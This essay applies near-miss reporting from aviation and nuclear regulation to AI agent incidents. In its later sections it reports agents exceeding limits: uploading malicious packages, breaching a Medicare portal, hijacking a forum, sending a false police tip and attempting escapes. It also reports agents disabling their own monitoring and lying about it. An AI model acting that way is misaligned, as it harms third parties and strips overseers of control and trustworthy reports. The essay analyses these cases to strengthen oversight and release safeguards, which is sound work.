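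How people interpret a near miss also affects how they respond to risk. A 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened (summary quoted in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). NASA could have described the worst O-ring damage of 1985 either way, as a case in which the backup ring held or as one in which only the backup ring was left.

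A false alarm does not always make people careless either. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first missed the state, but the researchers found no sign that this made residents ignore the warnings about the second.

Organizations can influence how people interpret near misses. Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Edward Rogers of NASA found in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016) that people recognized near misses better when the organization's messages stressed safety and the importance of the project. An AI developer could apply this with little effort by requiring every incident report to state what would have happened without the lucky circumstance.

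### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

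The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees or makes a mistake sends NASA a report. Analysts with long experience in aviation read it and may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. The analysts remove other identifying details and add the report to a public database. If the danger seems urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, although NASA cannot order a fix.

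The FAA will generally not fine people or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. People now file around 100,000 reports a year, but because reporting is voluntary, the total cannot show how common a problem is. Reports may rise because danger has increased or because people trust the system more.

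### Calculating how close a reactor came to disaster

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts a number on near misses. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later, the same sequence at Three Mile Island melted part of the core. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme partly in response. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), it works as follows:

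1. The company running a reactor reports an event to the NRC.
2. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, compares the report with set criteria, such as a loss of outside power. This removes about 85 percent of reports.
3. An NRC analyst checks the rest and drops any that a simple calculation shows to be minor.
4. For those that remain, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that reactor. Whatever failed in reality also fails in the model, which then gives the chance that enough other things would have failed to damage the core.
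5. If the chance is at least one in a million, the event is a precursor. At one in a thousand it is a "significant" precursor, and the NRC reports it to Congress.
6. A second analyst checks the work, and the company has 30 days to comment on any precursor before the NRC publishes it.

If equipment was faulty but no emergency occurred, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Analysts used this method for Davis-Besse's next famous problem, in 2002.

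Workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the pressurized water over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The leak had probably lasted six to eight years. Rust and boric acid had been clogging air filters in the building since 1999, and staff had responded by changing the filters more often. NEI Magazine reports that the NRC criticized an attitude at the company that such cracking "can't happen".

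Two more faults came to light after the shutdown. Debris could have blocked the sump, a drain that collects spilled water for pumps to return to the core, and could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) assessed all three faults together over a one-year period.

| How the core could have suffered damage | Calculation | Chance in the year |
|---|---|---|
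| A large break opens, the sump clogs, and operators cannot restore cooling | 0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.42% |
| A medium break opens, the high-pressure pumps fail, and operators cool the reactor too slowly to use other pumps | 0.015 × 1 × 0.06 | 0.09% |
| A medium break opens, the sump clogs, and operators cannot restore cooling | 0.015 × 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.02% |
| All other routes | – | 0.09% |
| Total | – | 0.62% |

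The estimated total is about 1 in 160 (0.6 percent), roughly 100 times the reactor's normal risk. The NRC could not calculate a proper margin of error, so it varied the assumptions and got results from about 0.2 to 3 percent.

The NRC also calculated the risk as it would have looked before anyone found the hole. In late 2001 its staff had prepared an order to shut the reactor by 31 December and inspect it for cracks. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the company resisted and the NRC let the reactor run until 16 February. The NRC put the added risk from cracks alone at 0.0006 percent for about six weeks of operation. Counting a full year with cracks raised the figure to 0.005 percent, adding the hole raised it to 0.06 percent, and adding the sump and pump faults raised it to 0.6 percent. The first figure, which was closest to the one the decision-makers needed,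 was a thousand times lower than the last, mostly because they did not know about the other faults.

### Do these systems prevent accidents?

Deaths on US airlines have fallen enormously since 1976, but confidential reports can't take all the credit, because airlines also got better engines, flight simulators, and instruments that warn of mountains and other aircraft. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley tested the link between near misses and safety more directly in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), using US airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that carried no clear warning. This suggests that airlines can learn from near misses, but tend to ignore the kind that a reporting system would be most useful for finding.

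The nuclear record is encouraging but no more conclusive. The NRC lists eight significant precursors between May 1985 and February 2002 and none from then until July 2024. Such a long gap is unlikely to be luck, but reactors and their operators improved for many reasons, and the NRC does not estimate how many accidents the programme prevented. Davis-Besse appears on the list twice. An equipment failure and an operator's error there in 1985 led to an estimated 1 in 100 chance of core damage, but this did not prevent the events of 2002.

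### The close calls near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a published route that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum height over the riverbank would have had about 75 feet of vertical clearance, and less if it strayed over the water.

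The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that several organizations had recorded the danger for years before the midair collision near Reagan National Airport (DCA). *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the evidence.

| Record | What it showed | What the FAA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports, Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 close calls between helicopters and airplanes | Did not identify the risk |
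| Automated reports, Jun 2022 to May 2025 | 874 potentially risky events in the area | Classed none as a near midair collision |
| Radar data from 2018 onward | 348 encounters within 500 feet | Did not use it to look for close encounters |
| Controllers' proposals after a near collision in 2013 | The route should move or close | Rejected them or did not act |
| Yearly review of helicopter routes | – | Could not show that it had done the reviews |

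The reporting systems had worked to the extent that controllers filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. But the FAA staff who reviewed the automated reports mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Pilots were allowed to keep clear of other aircraft by sight, so a very close encounter could be within the rules. The controllers who understood the danger could not move the route. Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in passing jets. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

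By contrast, pilots in the Army helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident, and the Army did not monitor how high its helicopters flew on the routes.

The years without a collision were weak evidence of safety. Even if all 348 of the closest encounters had ended harmlessly, the collision risk in each could still have been as high as 0.9 percent under the zero-failure formula. At the NTSB's average of 5.6 such encounters a month, a risk that high would mean a collision about every 20 months.

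The FAA could fairly argue that the raw counts were hard to interpret before the accident. Nobody had agreed on how close was too close, so it was hard to tell whether this airport was unusual, whereas the NTSB knew afterward which airport to examine. But that does not excuse ignoring the controllers, who had identified the right place. The NTSB recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database, which would make it possible to compare airports.

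### Incident logs for AI agents

METR proposed something similar for AI after the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the plan, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log every case of an agent seriously defying its developer's or user's intentions and would investigate the worst ones. Independent researchers would lead the investigations, or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at the major developers in its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR (2026) grades incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and one for what it did to avoid detection.

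Investigators would first establish what happened, including whether the agent deceived anyone and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and check whether the company's fix addresses it. They would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing narrower findings sooner.

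*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds. Some lie in the system, such as dangerous material in its training data. Others lie in its circumstances, such as a malicious instruction hidden in an email, or in its reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. Public incident databases usually lack the logs that investigators need to tell these apart.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the Claude models' instructions in this and similar incidents described a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected the test to the internet by mistake. To check whether this misinformation explained the attack, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic reports that Mythos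 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Correcting the connection was necessary, but it would not have fixed the model's behavior.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published six other cases and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one of the six cases, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

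By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In a June case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

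On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An unexplained case like this deserves more attention than many with worse consequences, because monitoring is one of the safeguards that turn other failures into near misses.

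Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

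Anthropic judged the impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a strong response to a near miss because the company acted on what could have happened. The drawback is that tests without internet access are less like real use, and a model may more easily identify them as tests.

An earlier review by Anthropic was closer to a true near-miss log. The company searched transcripts of recent tests for escaped agents and found none that had broken out to reach forbidden outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports that models had used several configuration mistakes, none of which compromised outside systems. Although it had found no harm, Anthropic also built a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

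### Making incidents count in the next release

The late discoveries matter for release decisions. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, nearly two weeks before it published the first six cases under its new process, so outsiders could not take those cases into account. The people who approved the release may not have known about all of them either. A company could prevent this by finishing a search of its recent logs before each release meeting.

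Companies should also decide in advance what counts as serious, and judge an incident by what could plausibly have happened rather than by the damage done. A program can assign the first rating using simple criteria, such as whether the model accessed a system outside the test. A person could raise that rating freely but lower it only with a written reason. This would have helped at the FAA, where successive reviewers could each decide that an automated report described nothing dangerous.

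An unresolved serious incident should count as an unmet requirement at the next release meeting, even if an older model caused it. The release team could clear it by showing that the new model does not behave that way or that a tested safeguard would stop it. Otherwise the team would need an exception. If the same kind of incident happens again, its rating should go up. NASA did the reverse when staff stopped following up damage that resembled earlier damage. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend investigating odd behaviour instead of classifying it as a risk the company has already accepted.

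Acting on near misses would be unworkable if every small oddity could hold up a release. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids a similar problem by using published criteria to discard most reports early and spending its effort on the rest.

### Could frequent disclosure make incidents seem routine?

The public and the companies' own staff might learn from monthly lists of low-harm incidents that agents misbehave without serious consequences. NASA came to treat O-ring damage as routine in much the same way. Frequent false alarms can also dull people's response to real ones, a problem air traffic controllers face. Research that Homendy cites estimates that 81 to 87 percent of their conflict alerts are a nuisance. In the half hour before the collision near Reagan National, the alert could be heard behind 18 of the controller's transmissions.

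Keeping near misses secret would still be worse. Pilots have filed reports for half a century without aviation becoming careless, and the German forum case shows that hidden incidents can come out anyway. The experiments on near misses tested how individuals judge single events, so they don't establish how people respond to years of public reports. They do suggest that wording matters. "No customer data left the system" encourages relief, whereas "the agent had the password and nothing would have stopped it from copying the data" describes the same event as a near disaster.

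Companies could also publish how much activity they searched, since companies that search more will find more incidents. But dividing Anthropic's incidents by the 481 million transcripts it searched would make the danger look tiny, because most of the agents in those transcripts had no chance to attack a real system. The useful figure is the share of agents that misbehaved among those that had the chance.

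### A precursor calculation for an AI agent

In an invented example, a developer runs 40,000 coding tasks in one month. A network filter should keep its agents away from a partner company's servers, but someone has left it off. Twelve agents try to reach the servers. Three of them find a working password, get in, read a few files and leave. The harm to avoid, equivalent to core damage in a nuclear reactor, is an agent destroying or publishing the partner's customer records.

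| Step | Chance | Evidence | Can anyone estimate it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to reach the servers | 12 in 40,000 | Complete logs | Yes |
| The filter fails | 100% | It was off | Yes |
| The agent finds a working password | 25% | 3 of 12 attempts | Roughly; 5 to 57% is plausible |
| The agent destroys or publishes records | 2% | 4 of 200 replays in a copy of the network | No; agents may have recognized the replays as tests |
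| The monitor fails to stop it in time | 10% | 5 of 50 drills | Not for an agent that hides what it is doing |

Following the NRC's method, the analyst takes the failures that happened as given and asks what else could have gone wrong. Three agents got in, so the chance that at least one would have caused the harm is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)^3, or about 0.6 percent.

That result depends heavily on the replays. The only evidence from the real servers is that none of the three agents did damage, which is compatible with each having up to a 63 percent chance of doing so. Using 63 percent instead of 2 percent raises the result from 0.6 to 18 percent. It would be higher still if an agent could also hide from the monitor.

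The formula also assumes that the agents act independently. Copies of the same model may share a flaw or pass each other passwords, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they learned. Nuclear analysts have decades of data on how often one cause disables several pumps at once, but nobody has comparable data on copies of the same model.

Despite the wide range, the calculation can guide a release decision. If customers ran ten times as many tasks a month under the same conditions, about 30 agents would get in, and the monthly chance of harm would be between 6 and 86 percent. Even 6 percent is unacceptable. A filter that stopped 99 percent of attempts would cut the range to between 0.06 and 1.9 percent, so the developer should repair and test the filter before spending months on better replays. If the release limit fell between 0.06 and 1.9 percent, the committee should use the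 1.9 percent estimate, because otherwise the developer would benefit from leaving the hardest step unmeasured.
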